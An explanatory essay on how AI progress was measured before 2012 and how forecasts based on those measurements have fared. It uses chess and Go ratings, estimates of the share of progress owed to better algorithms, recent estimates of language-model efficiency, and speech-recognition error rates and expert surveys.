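# The pace of AI progress before 2012 and the forecasts made from it

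## What was measured, what had been expected, and how to judge a forecast

Between about 2002 and 2012, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) measured progress separately in each field. Builders of chess programs compared ratings, and speech researchers counted the words their systems got wrong. Universities and government agencies ran recurring contests with published scores. Fewer people used those scores, the growth of computing power or the judgement of experts to predict what machines would do ten, twenty or thirty years later. As of late 2026, enough time has passed to check some of those predictions.

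The fields were narrow, and a program that played strong chess could not read a sentence. Most of the work was statistical. Earlier programmers had written rules by hand, but researchers in the 2000s collected examples and fitted a program to them. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who said of then-recent machine translation that researchers took a huge collection of texts with their translations, extracted every pattern they could find, and tuned the result.

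People compared such systems using benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so results from different years can be compared. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested speech recognition and translation. The PASCAL challenges tested object recognition in photographs, and in some years the organisers ran new programs on an earlier year's pictures to make the scores comparable.

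Davis thought that many of these scores were reaching plateaus, years in which a score hardly improves. A very simple method often does fairly well at the start. For example, a program that links each pronoun to the most recent noun it could refer to is right perhaps 75 or 80 percent of the time. Moderate work then brings a visible gain, and great effort with a lot of data brings a little more. After that, in Davis's experience, each further point is very hard to get. He expected most vision and language software to level off well below human ability, with important exceptions.

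Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data, was then one method among several. It became the dominant one after October 2012, when Geoffrey Hinton's group won an image-recognition contest by a much larger margin than researchers in the field had expected. A trend break is a lasting change in the rate of progress that the earlier data did not show. Anyone who forecast by extending the curves of the 2000s was assuming that no trend break would occur.

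### Earlier expectations

Few researchers in the 2000s spoke of human-level AI, meaning a machine that does most intellectual work at least as well as a typical person, although their predecessors had discussed it freely.

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. He also predicted that in about fifty years, a computer with about a billion bits of storage would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of answering correctly after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on machines that imitate particular people, rightly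 separates this forecast from the test itself.

The hardware Turing expected arrived on time. The Manchester computer of his day stored about 165,000 bits, and an ordinary home computer in 2000 held well over a billion on its disk. His date for the program was too early by about a quarter of a century. Strong results came only from about 2023, with large language models, which learn to produce text from the statistics of vast amounts of writing. According to *AI Can Seem More Human than Real Humans*, a UC San Diego statement on a peer-reviewed study, interrogators judged suitably prompted models to be human as often as they judged actual humans to be. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) ran the game in Finnish and had predicted that judges would beat chance. The judges named the machine correctly in 17 of 36 games, wrongly in 16, and could not decide in three. With so few games, the margin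 of error is roughly sixteen points either way, but even the top of that range is below Turing's 70 percent.

The founders of AI research hoped for more progress, and sooner. In 1955 four of them proposed a summer study at Dartmouth College, where ten men would spend two months on machines that use language, form abstractions and improve themselves. They expected a significant advance on at least one of these problems. Herbert Simon said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1959 that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, to within a factor of 1.5. In 1962 he gave 1978 as the year when machines would begin to transform science, and by 1970 he had moved his date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to 1994, give or take ten years. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that people would substantially solve the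 problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation.

In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) checked the original texts and found the usual story of early hype somewhat exaggerated. Simon's famous 1960 prediction that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do comes from a passage about which jobs people would keep. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as promising a machine of average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it, and the article contains clear errors on other matters. Some prominent researchers were also sceptical. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and was one of the four Dartmouth organisers, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came.

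Even with those corrections, the optimists were badly wrong, and later researchers knew it. In the 1970s the US defence research agency cut its AI funding, and after a critical report by James Lighthill the British government ended support at all but two universities. Funding returned in the early 1980s for expert systems, programs that reproduce a specialist's decisions in one narrow task, and the industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Muehlhauser interprets that boom as excitement about commercial products, with little of it about human-level AI. Senior researchers introduced the phrase "AI winter" at a panel in 1984, near the height of the boom, to warn their colleagues that overpromising would harm the field. Researchers surveyed experts in 1972 and 2005 about when human-level AI would come, but Muehlhauser knew of no such survey in between.

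### Why speed depends on the scale

Suppose a speech system gets 40 percent of words wrong, and measurements at equal intervals afterwards give 20, 10 and 5 percent.

| Measurement | Error rate | Gain in percentage points | Share of remaining errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | – | – |
| 2 | 20% | 20 | half |
| 3 | 10% | 10 | half |
| 4 | 5% | 5 | half |

Whether progress is slowing depends on how it is measured. As the error rate falls from 40 percent to 20, 10 and then 5, each gain in percentage points is half the one before, but the proportional improvement is constant. After *n* intervals the error rate is 40 × (1/2)ⁿ percent, which makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Forecasts from the same data therefore diverge quickly. Given only the first two figures, a forecaster who extrapolated in percentage points would have predicted an error rate of zero at the third measurement,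 while one who extrapolated the halving would have correctly predicted 10 percent. By the fourth measurement, a reader who watches the gains shrink may conclude that progress has stalled, although researchers are still removing half of the remaining errors in each interval.

Grace makes the general point that progress slowing by one measure is always accelerating by another. Her examples are translation and chess. A point of accuracy gained at 90 percent arguably adds much more to the usefulness of translation software than a point gained at 30 percent. (At 90 percent it removes a tenth of the remaining errors, at 30 percent only a seventieth.) In chess, each doubling of a program's speed doubles the number of positions it can examine but adds a roughly constant amount to its Elo rating, a scale on which the gap between two players gives their chances of winning. Exponential growth in positions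 examined therefore corresponds to roughly linear growth in Elo.

The right scale depends on what the system is for. A company that pays typists to correct a machine's transcripts saves the most from the step from 40 to 20 percent, while one that wants to do without typists may gain nothing until the last step.

Changing the scale does not remove every apparent slowdown, however. Reported accuracy in parsing, or working out the grammatical structure of a sentence, rose from between 60 and 77 percent in 1989 to 90 percent in 1992 and 93.2 percent in 2008. The error rate fell by more than half in the first three years and by about a third in the next sixteen. Progress slowed on either scale, although the comparison is rough because the tests differ.

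Measured progress also depends on what people choose to measure. Grace expects easily measured qualities to improve faster than vague ones, especially when researchers use the measurements to guide their work. Speech recognition, for example, is easy to score in a quiet room with one speaker, but the range of situations in which it works is much harder to measure, so benchmarks tend to overstate the field's progress. The bias is worse when people choose the test problems afterwards, as the compilers of retrospective surveys do. Grace found that programs for solving a standard type of logic puzzle improved by 5 to 15 percent a year in regular competitions but significantly faster in retrospective surveys, so she trusts competitions more.

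Turing's game has a different weakness as a measure of progress. A program that fooled nobody in 2003 or in 2008 may have improved a great deal in between, but a pass-or-fail result would not show it. In *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?*, Cohen (2005) asked which tests help researchers make progress, and found that Turing's had only some of the qualities he was looking for.

### From a measurement to a forecast

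The simplest way to forecast from a curve is trend extrapolation, which continues a measured past rate of change into the future. The standard example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years. People also use the name loosely for the steady fall in the price of computing. Doubling every two years multiplies the count by 32 in ten years, about 1,000 in twenty and about 33,000 in thirty. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, call Moore's law a highly successful non-causal model, meaning that forecasters can extend the trend without understanding what drives it.

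Using Moore's law to date anything other than transistors requires further assumptions. A forecaster who says that human-level AI will come when computers reach a certain speed can take the date for that speed from the trend, but must judge whether the speed is enough. Turing's billion bits show that the hardware date can be about right while that judgement is badly wrong. The forecaster must also make an assumption about algorithmic progress, which is the improvement in performance on the same hardware that comes from better methods. Steady engineering may deliver that progress on schedule. But if the goal needs a new idea, Armstrong and colleagues argue, its date is about as hard to predict as the date when a famous open conjecture in mathematics will be proved.

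To take the outside view is to forecast from the record of similar past cases, setting aside the details of the present one. This improves accuracy in at least some domains, but someone has to decide which cases are similar, and early AI shows how much the forecast depends on that choice. Armstrong and colleagues interpret the Dartmouth organisers as having implicitly relied on an outside view, because they had a long record of building simple models that worked on hard problems, and intelligence looked like another such problem. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus also took the outside view in 1965, but he drew his past cases from AI itself. He saw early success followed by lofty claims, then unexpected difficulty and disappointment, and he correctly predicted more of the same for the years that followed.

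Expert judgement, the remaining method, works best where experts quickly learn of their mistakes. A weather forecaster knows the next day whether it rained, but someone who predicts when human-level AI will arrive may wait decades to find out. Armstrong and colleagues therefore expect experts' dates to be unreliable, and they also tested this on a collection of past predictions.

### Grading a forecast

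To be graded, a forecast needs a claim definite enough to turn out false, a date, and some indication of how probable the forecaster thought it. Turing's forecast comes close, because it specifies five minutes of questioning and a pass mark. Minsky's 1961 statement that machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime" is too vague to grade. Minsky died in 2016, but the statement can't be marked wrong because it claimed only that this might happen.

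Two people who both forecast "2040" may be predicting different events, so the definition in a forecast matters as much as the date. Good's ultraintelligent machine would far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, which is a much higher bar than matching a typical person at most intellectual work.

Judging a forecast also depends on its horizon, the stretch of time it covers. Ten years from 2012 ended in 2022, twenty end in 2032 and thirty in 2042, so in late 2026 only the ten-year forecasts can be graded in full. Grading the longer ones early biases the tally in favour of optimists over sceptics. A 2012 forecast that machines would do a certain thing by 2042 may already have been proved right but cannot yet have been proved wrong, while the reverse is true of a forecast that they would still be unable to do it in 2042.

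If a forecaster gives an event a 10 percent chance and it does not happen, that alone does not refute the forecast, since the forecaster thought this outcome nine times likelier than the alternative. The outcome can still help compare forecasters. If a rival gave the same event a 90 percent chance, the evidence favours the first forecaster by nine to one, because the first gave the actual outcome a 90 percent chance and the rival gave it only 10 percent. Testing the 10 percent figure itself requires many such forecasts, about a tenth of which should come true. The forecasts should also be reasonably independent. Twenty people who all rely on the same reading of Moore's law will be right or wrong together, so their agreement adds little evidence.

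Forecasters of human-level AI often give a median, which for one person is the year by which they think the event has a 50 percent chance of happening, and for a group is the middle answer. When one person's median year passes without the event, the outcome is one they had given about a 50 percent chance. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine was "more probable than not" within the twentieth century, and its failure to appear is mild evidence against his judgement. The guess he made in 1959 was bolder because it gave a window of twenty years multiplied or divided by one and a half, or about 1972 to 1989, and that whole window passed without the guess coming true.

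In the 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 percent expected computers to reach adult human-level intelligence within twenty years, 32 percent in twenty to fifty years, and 42 percent after more than fifty years. Computers had not reached that level by 2022, so only the last group could still be right. The survey results include no confidence levels, so it is impossible to say how badly the others erred.

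Whether a forecast was reasonable when it was made is also separate from whether it came true. People who know the outcome tend to think that everyone should have seen it coming, so Armstrong and colleagues advise judging a forecast by its original wording and the knowledge of its day, leaving out the forecaster's later explanations. They rate the Dartmouth proposal highly by that standard. Its organisers included people who had designed working computers, they broke the problem into parts, and nobody in 1955 had solid grounds for calling the tasks infeasible. Dreyfus had no background in computing, so a careful reader in 1965 would have had good reason to trust the Dartmouth group over him, although he turned out to be more accurate.

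## Chess, Go and the share owed to better algorithms

In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would win the world chess championship within ten years. It took forty years for one to beat the champion, when IBM's Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997. Programmers estimated the strength of their chess programs for much of that time and afterwards, so chess has one of the longest measured records in AI. The record is less complete for Go, a board game in which two players surround territory with black and white stones. In 2012 professionals still beat the best Go programs in games without a handicap.

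With games, anyone can also run an old program and a new one on the same computer to find out how much of the improvement came from better methods and how much from faster machines. This comparison is hard to make in other fields.

### Elo points and Go ranks

An Elo rating goes up after a win and down after a loss, by an amount that depends on the opponent's rating. If the stronger player is *d* points ahead, that player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

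E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For a lead of 100 rating points, 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, so E is 1/1.56, or 0.64. The stronger player should score about 64 points in 100 games. The expected score rises to 76 percent for a lead of 200 rating points and 91 percent for a lead of 400.

Amateur Go players start at about 30 kyu and improve to 1 kyu, then rise from 1 dan (shodan) to 7 dan, or to 9 dan on KGS, an internet server where many programs played. If two amateurs are three ranks apart, giving the weaker one about three extra stones at the start makes the game roughly even. Professionals have a separate scale from 1 to 9 dan with much smaller steps, and even a 1-dan professional is stronger than almost every amateur.

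### Grace's six domains

In a 2013 report, Katja Grace collected records of this kind for six areas. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published the report, wanted evidence on how fast an AI might improve once its progress depended on improving its own algorithms. Besides the games, she covered logic solvers, factoring, physics simulation, industrial planning, and machine learning, where she gathered error rates for tasks such as speech and vision.

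| Area | Rate of progress | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | About 50 Elo points a year over four decades | Rating lists |
| Go | About one stone a year over three decades | Contests, server ranks, practitioners' estimates |
| Boolean satisfiability | 5–15% a year | Competitions, 2007–2011 |
| Mixed integer programming | Some solvers doubled in speed each year | Tests of successive versions |
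| Factoring | The record grew by about 5.5 digits a year | Published records |
| Physics simulation | Software gave about half of the gain | A report arguing for more funding |

She estimated that, overall, gains from better algorithms had been 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from better hardware, so algorithms account for between a third and half of all progress.

The evidence behind these rows varies widely in quality. A satisfiability solver decides whether the variables in a logical formula can take values that make the whole formula true. Grace had 190,074 timings from three competitions, but organisers changed most of the problems each time, and she could use only 189 of the industrial and handcrafted ones to compare one competition with the next. On those, the best solving time fell by an average of 19 percent a year, which is outside the 5–15 percent in her summary. It fell by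 13 percent a year between 2007 and 2009 and by 36 percent a year between 2009 and 2011. Solving times improved more on harder problems than on easy ones.

Retrospective figures, which Grace trusts less, show much faster progress. João Marques-Silva, who works on these solvers, listed a problem that took 1,805 seconds to solve in 1994 and 0.01 seconds in 2001. He chose his examples to show how fast the field had moved, and the hardware he used is unclear.

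Mixed integer programming has a similar problem. It means finding the best plan when some quantities must be whole numbers, such as how many lorries to send. The yearly doubling comes from a serious test, which ran versions of a commercial solver from 1991 to 2007 on 1,852 real problems, apparently on the same hardware. But Grace notes that people drew attention to this field because it had improved so much. For a related class of problems, she cites a 3,300-fold speedup from algorithms and a 1,600-fold speedup from hardware before 2004, then very little from algorithms until 2011. Extending the algorithmic trend from 2004 would therefore have greatly overestimated progress within a few years.

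In factoring, the record number got longer at a steady rate, but the later records also took about ten thousand times as much computing as those of 1990, so Grace couldn't tell how much of the progress was algorithmic.

The six areas aren't a random sample either. A reply under the online announcement of Grace's report suggested that the choice depended largely on which data were easiest to get. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeated her estimate of 50 to 100 percent "with low confidence", and that level of confidence seems right.

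### Separating software from hardware

The cleanest evidence in the report comes from chess. One public rating list put Rybka 1.1, the best program of 2006, at 2,892 points and a later version, Rybka 4.1, at 3,102. The difference is 210 points (Grace's text has 204), so the later version should score about 77 percent against the earlier one. Both ratings are for equivalent hardware, so faster machines can't explain any of the gain. On the same organisation's main list, the best program using the same number of processors, Komodo, was 256 points above Rybka 1.1. That is about 37 points a year from software alone over the roughly seven years to 2013.

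Measuring the effect of hardware requires running the same program on different machines. In 2008 the Swedish Chess Computer Association moved its tests to computers with twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system, and the average program gained 120 points. Grace subtracted the gains that other tests suggested for the cores and the operating system, which left between 0 and 30 points for the doubled speed. The rule of thumb among programmers was 60 points per doubling. In experiments in the 1970s, each extra level of search had added about 200 points. Searching one level deeper takes about six times the speed, so this works out at 77 points per doubling.

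Estimates of software's share depend on which of these numbers is used. Suppose that speed doubles every two years and ratings rise by 50 points a year. At 77 points per doubling, faster processors account for about 39 of the 50 points and leave 11 for everything else. The folklore figure leaves 20, and Grace's subtraction leaves at least 35. Software's share could be anywhere from about a fifth to more than two thirds. Grace's estimate of about half is a sensible middle, and she describes the evidence as very noisy.

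The four-decade average also obscures how uneven progress was in the last few years. Between 1985 and 2007 the top rating on the Swedish list rose fairly smoothly. After that, nearly all of the gain came in one jump around the end of 2008, when Rybka 3 appeared. The Swedish testers introduced Rybka 3 and their new computers together, so the effects of the program and the hardware can't be separated using their list alone, but two other lists show a large jump at the same time without any change of hardware. Ratings then hardly moved until 2013. This didn't fit well with a popular theory that open-source programs had sped up the whole field. Robert Houdart, whose program Houdini was then the strongest, said he owed a great deal to open-source code, but Grace saw no general acceleration in the ratings.

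A forecaster in 2012 could have used the data on chess programs to predict either continued gains of 50 Elo points a year or a plateau. The plateau would have been the worse forecast, because the programs began improving again. In 2020 Stockfish, the leading open-source program, adopted a small neural network to evaluate positions.

In 2010 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology had made a much bolder claim than Grace's, that in many areas the gains from algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from faster processors. Its example, from the German mathematician Martin Grötschel, was a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and methods of 1988 but took about a minute in 2003, a 43-million-fold improvement. Faster processors accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for roughly 43,000.

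Because the two factors multiply, they should be compared by growth rate. Over fifteen years, a factor of 1,000 means machines got 58 percent faster each year, and a factor of 43,000 means algorithms doubled in speed each year. On a logarithmic scale, the algorithms contributed about one and a half times as much as the hardware. That is above Grace's range, but whether "vastly" is accurate depends largely on the choice of scale. Grace also thought Grötschel had very likely picked the problem because its speedup was large.

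Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, also criticized the council for relying on one example. They used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 papers to trace 113 families of exact algorithms, which guarantee the right answer. Nearly half of the families had improved little or not at all, while 14 percent had improved by more than 1,000 percent a year, usually because someone had found a way to avoid a calculation that grew exponentially. The typical family improved by 6 percent a year on problems with a thousand items, 15 percent with a million and 28 percent with a billion. Hardware improved faster than most families at all three sizes, so the council had presented a minority of algorithms as typical.

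Sherry and Thompson found large and infrequent steps, while Grace found improvements small enough to make a fairly smooth curve. The apparent conflict is probably due to the different things they measured. Sorting a list improves only when somebody finds a new method, but a chess program contains hundreds of parts that its author can adjust.

### Monte Carlo tree search

The approach that worked in chess had failed in Go. A chess program looks several moves ahead and scores the positions it reaches with a formula that depends heavily on counting the pieces. Go has far more legal moves per turn, about 250 compared with 35, and nobody had a good formula for judging who is ahead in the middle of a game. Until 2000, programs that won a contest called the Ing Cup could play strong young trainees for prizes, but they needed handicaps of more than ten stones to win.

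In 2006 the French computer scientist Rémi Coulom described Monte Carlo tree search, which he used in his program Crazy Stone. The program builds a tree of possible moves by repeating four steps:

1. Starting from the current position, it follows moves already in the tree until it reaches a position with a move it has not tried.
2. It adds that move to the tree.
3. It plays the rest of the game very quickly, with largely random moves for both sides. This is a playout.
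4. It adds the result to the record of every move on the path it took.

After thousands of playouts it plays the move that it has tried most often. The first step needs a rule for choosing between moves that look good so far and moves it knows little about. A widely used rule, also from 2006, picks the move with the highest value of

w/n + c √(ln N / n)

where *w* is the number of wins in *n* playouts through that move, *N* is the number of playouts through the position, and *c* is a constant. Suppose that *c* is 1 and there are two moves. One has won 60 of 100 playouts, the other 5 of 10. The first scores 0.60 + 0.22 = 0.82, and the second scores 0.50 + 0.69 = 1.19. The program tries the second move next, although it has done worse, because ten playouts are weak evidence. If the move keeps losing, its score falls and the program goes back to the first.

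The method needs no formula for judging a position because it evaluates each one from the results of playouts. It also concentrates the search on promising moves and can use almost any amount of computing power.

The early success of such programs led some people to think they contained no knowledge of Go. *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012), a blog post by a shodan-level player, made this claim about Zen, the strongest program of the time, but readers pointed out that Zen had hard-coded patterns in its playouts and special code for several common situations. One reader added that changing the goal from the largest margin to the highest chance of winning could be worth several stones. In his experience, about nine in ten reasonable-looking additions made a program weaker, and it could take thousands of games to find out. He thought a main cause of the progress was the habit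 of testing each change this way, which came in with the new method.

More hardware also helped, though each doubling of computation added less than the one before. Grace reports experiments in which a doubling in the middle of the range added around 100 Elo points, so that a program would beat a copy of itself with half the computing power about 65 percent of the time. She thought hardware could account for about half of the progress in Go too.

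### Extending Zen's line

Zen reached 1 dan on KGS in 2009, 3 dan in 2010, 4 dan in 2011 and 5 dan by early 2012. Grace, whose data run into 2013, put its progress at close to one dan a year, about her average for all Go programs over three decades. On 17 March 2012 Zen, running on four linked PCs, played the 9-dan professional Masaki Takemiya. It won by 11 points with five handicap stones and then by 20 points with four, according to American Go E-Journal's *Zen Computer Go Program Beats Takemiya With Just 4 Stones* (2012).

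Anyone could have extended those figures in a straight line. The second and third columns below do so from 2012, at one dan and one stone a year.

| Year | KGS rank on the line | Stones needed against a 9-dan professional | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 5 dan | 4 | Zen beat Takemiya with four stones |
| 2013 | 6 dan | 3 | Crazy Stone beat Yoshio Ishida, also 9 dan, with four stones |
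| 2014 | 7 dan | 2 | Crazy Stone lost an even match to a 6-dan amateur |
| 2015 | 8 dan | 1 | AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 |
| 2016 | 9 dan | 0 | AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| 2017 | above the scale | – | AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, 3–0 |

The line gives 2016 for an even game with a 9-dan professional. Takemiya was 61 and past his best, so a careful forecaster would have allowed another year or two for the world's top player, giving 2017 or 2018. Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of his generation, lost in March 2016 and Ke Jie lost in May 2017, so the extrapolation was close even though it rested on a server rank and two handicap games.

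Most people who knew the game and guessed a date were further off. In 1997 Darren Cook asked Go programmers and enthusiasts when computers would reach shodan and when they would beat the world champion. John Tromp, a researcher of about shodan strength, thought the answers too optimistic and bet $1,000 that no program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011. He won the bet in 2010 by four games to none. He played again in January 2012, about a year after the bet's deadline, and lost to Zen by three games to one.

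After that, people who followed the game tended to underestimate how fast programs would improve. On the day of the Takemiya games, a player wrote in the forum thread *Takemiya versus Zen19 on March 17* (2012) that he had not thought such progress at the middle dan ranks would be possible until at least 2020. Coulom, asked in 2014 when a machine would beat a top professional without a handicap, guessed ten years and added that he didn't like making predictions. Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of the builders of Deep Blue, was the exception. He wrote in 2007 that a Go machine of world-champion level was possible within ten years, though he expected it to use brute-force search, as Deep Blue had.

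So the line's forecast was several years closer than Coulom's and about as close as Hsu's. But it got the date right partly by luck, because the programs it described had fallen behind it. It implied that they would need three stones against a 9-dan professional in 2013 and one in 2015. At a conference in 2015, Zen still took four stones against professionals and won only one of its four games. Commenters on the 2012 blog post had also doubted the line's starting point. They argued that a KGS 5 dan was worth only about 3 dan in European tournaments, and that fast games made programs look stronger than they were because people blunder when they are short of time. A forecaster who updated the line every year would have been moving the date later just before AlphaGo appeared.

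DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google, kept Monte Carlo tree search in AlphaGo and added deep neural networks. DeepMind trained one network on about 30 million positions from human games to predict which moves a strong player would consider, and used it to narrow the search. It trained a second network on games the program had played against itself to estimate the chance of winning from a given position. AlphaGo combined that estimate with the result of a playout, so its evaluations depended much less on random moves.

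In DeepMind's tests, the version of AlphaGo that ran on a single machine gave Zen four handicap stones and still won 86 percent of the games. At one stone a year, that is more than four years of progress in one step. On DeepMind's Elo scale, the single-machine version was about 1,000 points above Zen, and spreading the program over 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips added only about 250 more. Some of the 1,000 points must also have come from hardware, since even the single machine had eight graphics chips, but most probably came from the new method.

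The older programs then improved quickly as their developers adopted neural networks too. Some time after AlphaGo's first victories, Zen beat a 6-dan professional with a two-stone handicap. Uberdude described this as a first for a commercially available program in *Zen beats pro with 2 stones handicap, another at EGC?*. According to computer-go.info, Zen and another program, Leela, split two even games with a 6-dan and a 3-dan professional in August 2017.

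Extrapolating Zen's progress would have given forecasters the right year for Go programs to reach the level of the top professionals, but no indication of what came next or reason to expect a method that worked beyond Go. In October 2017 DeepMind announced a version of AlphaGo that had learned entirely by playing itself, without any human games, and had beaten the version Lee faced by 100 games to none. Within two months the company had used essentially the same method for chess and for shogi, the Japanese form of chess.

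### Estimates for AI since 2025

Researchers now try to make Grace's split for large language models. They usually define algorithmic progress as the fall in the total amount of calculation, or training compute, needed to train a model to a fixed level of ability. If that amount falls threefold each year, a level of ability that takes 900 units of compute to reach this year will take 300 next year and 100 the year after.

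Nobody directly observes how much progress is owed to better algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that people generally estimate it as a residual. They measure how much models have improved, subtract the improvement expected from extra compute, and attribute the rest to algorithms. Economists estimate technological progress in the same way. Any error in the assumed effect of compute ends up in the estimate for algorithms.

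*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post from February 2026, sets out three similar estimates, in which the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every six to eight months, or falls roughly three- to fourfold a year. One is from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which tracked the price of reaching a given benchmark score and found that it fell about threefold a year after removing the effects of cheaper hardware and competition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold a year, from a 2024 study, and puts the growth in training compute for the largest models at about fivefold a year. On a logarithmic scale, that range makes the algorithmic gains about 43 to 111 percent as large as the gains from compute, surprisingly close to Grace's range. The comparison is loose, because much of the recent growth in compute comes from companies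 buying more chips, whereas Grace compared algorithms with better hardware. Two researchers quoted in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* also put software's share at about half.

Other estimates differ widely from these. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* identifies the models that reached each of several ability levels with less compute than any before them, and measures how fast the requirement fell. A similar exercise in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gave annual reductions from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold, though the paper describes the method as quite unreliable. At the low end, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes a factor of only 7.5 to algorithmic improvements shared across the industry, while compute at the frontier grew by a factor of nearly 5,000.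 On a logarithmic scale, the shared algorithmic gains were about a quarter as large as the gains from compute. Some developers also have their own methods, and the compute needed for a given ability differed between developers by a factor of up to 61.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews estimates whose error bars run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The author's best guess is tenfold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The estimates vary partly because developers seldom publish how much compute they used, so a trend may depend on a few models. Another reason is that much of the measured gain may come from better training data, including text written by stronger models. Such data makes it easier to match an ability that another developer has already reached, and may explain part of MIRI's very high figure.

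The remaining problem is that a better algorithm can help more at larger scale, as Sherry and Thompson had already found for ordinary algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the network design behind current language models, with an older design. As Epoch AI reports the results, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs thirty times larger. Extending the trend to the size of recent large models gives a factor of more than 20,000, although the experiments stopped about five orders of magnitude short of that. If the result holds, a single invention can look like years of steady algorithmic progress while companies are simply building larger models, and the share of progress owed to algorithms depends on the scale at which it is measured.

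The disagreement matters most to people who want to know whether AI systems that do AI research could speed up progress without more computers, which is close to the question behind Grace's report. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) simulated this possibility and found such an acceleration in 49 percent of runs. It happened in none of the fifth of runs with the slowest algorithmic progress and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

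## Speech recognition

Speech researchers had no opponents to play against, so they compared a program's transcript with one that a careful listener had typed. Their standard measure is the word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Here *S* is the number of words the program replaced with wrong ones, *D* the number it left out, *I* the number it added, and *N* the number in the correct transcript. Harper (2011) gives an example in *Babel*, a briefing on a US intelligence programme for transcribing little-studied languages. Someone says "it is hard to recognize speech" and the program writes "it's hard to wreck a nice beach". The scoring software accepts "it's" for "it is". "Wreck" and "beach" are wrong words, and "a" and "nice" are extra ones. That makes four errors for the six words spoken, or 66.7 percent.

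Word error rate can exceed 100 percent because added words count as errors. It also weights all words equally, so dropping "not" raises the rate no more than dropping "the".

### The NIST tests

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran public tests from the late 1980s, and added harder kinds of speech as programs improved on the easier ones. Harper's briefing reproduces NIST's chart of results up to May 2009, which shows an error rate of 2 to 4 percent for human transcribers. By the mid-1990s the best programs were close to that range on sentences read aloud from a 1,000-word vocabulary and on spoken requests for flight information.

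Broadcast news was harder, and in a 1995 pilot test the best program got 27 percent of words wrong. *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) reports that the lowest error rate was 16.2 percent in 1997 and 13.5 percent a year later. If the rate had kept falling by one sixth a year, it would have reached 4 percent by about 2005. But the 2009 chart still shows a "performance gap" between programs and people on both broadcast speech and telephone conversations.

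People in conversation hesitate, mumble and interrupt each other, which makes their speech harder to recognize than a news broadcast. In a 2008 evaluation of Dutch speech recognition, van Leeuwen, Kessens and colleagues (2009) found that the best error rate on Flemish speech was 15.9 percent for broadcast news and 46.1 percent for telephone calls.

Progress on telephone conversations appears to stop on the chart partly because NIST stopped testing programs on them. The last such test was in autumn 2004, according to NIST's summary of the series, *Rich Transcription Evaluation*. The tests of 2005, 2006, 2007 and 2009 covered only meetings in English. *The Rich Transcription 2007 Meeting Recognition Evaluation*, by Fiscus, Ajot and Garofolo, reports that the lowest error rates in 2007 with microphones placed away from the speakers were 40.6 percent for conference meetings, 49.8 percent for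 lectures and 48.4 percent for coffee breaks. Those figures include passages where up to four people spoke at once. *Making the most from multiple microphones in meeting recognition* gives lower rates for NIST's meeting tests, 25 to 35 percent, probably because it leaves out most of the overlapping speech.

Recognition of speech in meetings was still improving, but slowly. One group that entered both the 2007 and 2009 tests reduced its error rate by 6 to 13 percent of its earlier value, with a system that also ran five times faster.

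### Moore's surveys

Every six years from 1997, the British speech scientist Roger K. Moore gave attendees of a leading speech recognition workshop a list of milestones and asked them to name the year each would be reached, or to answer "never". The answers in 1997 were so negative that the participants agreed not to publish them, because they worried about the effect on funding agencies. They appeared in 2005 with the results of the second survey.

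*Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology* (Moore and Marxer, 2016) compares the first four surveys, and a later paper with the same main title (Moore and Marxer, 2023) adds a fifth. The years in the table are median answers.

| | 1997 | 2003 | 2009 | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 81 | 105 | 127 | 61 | 21 |
| Median for the twelve original milestones | 2010 | 2020 | 2028 | 2025 | 2030 |
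| "Never", share of answers | 17% | 22% | 28% | 17% | 2% |
| Dictation software on most new PCs | 2000 | 2010 | 2015 | 2016 | 2020 |
| Voice recognition common at home | 2007 | 2011 | 2020 | 2022 | 2022 |
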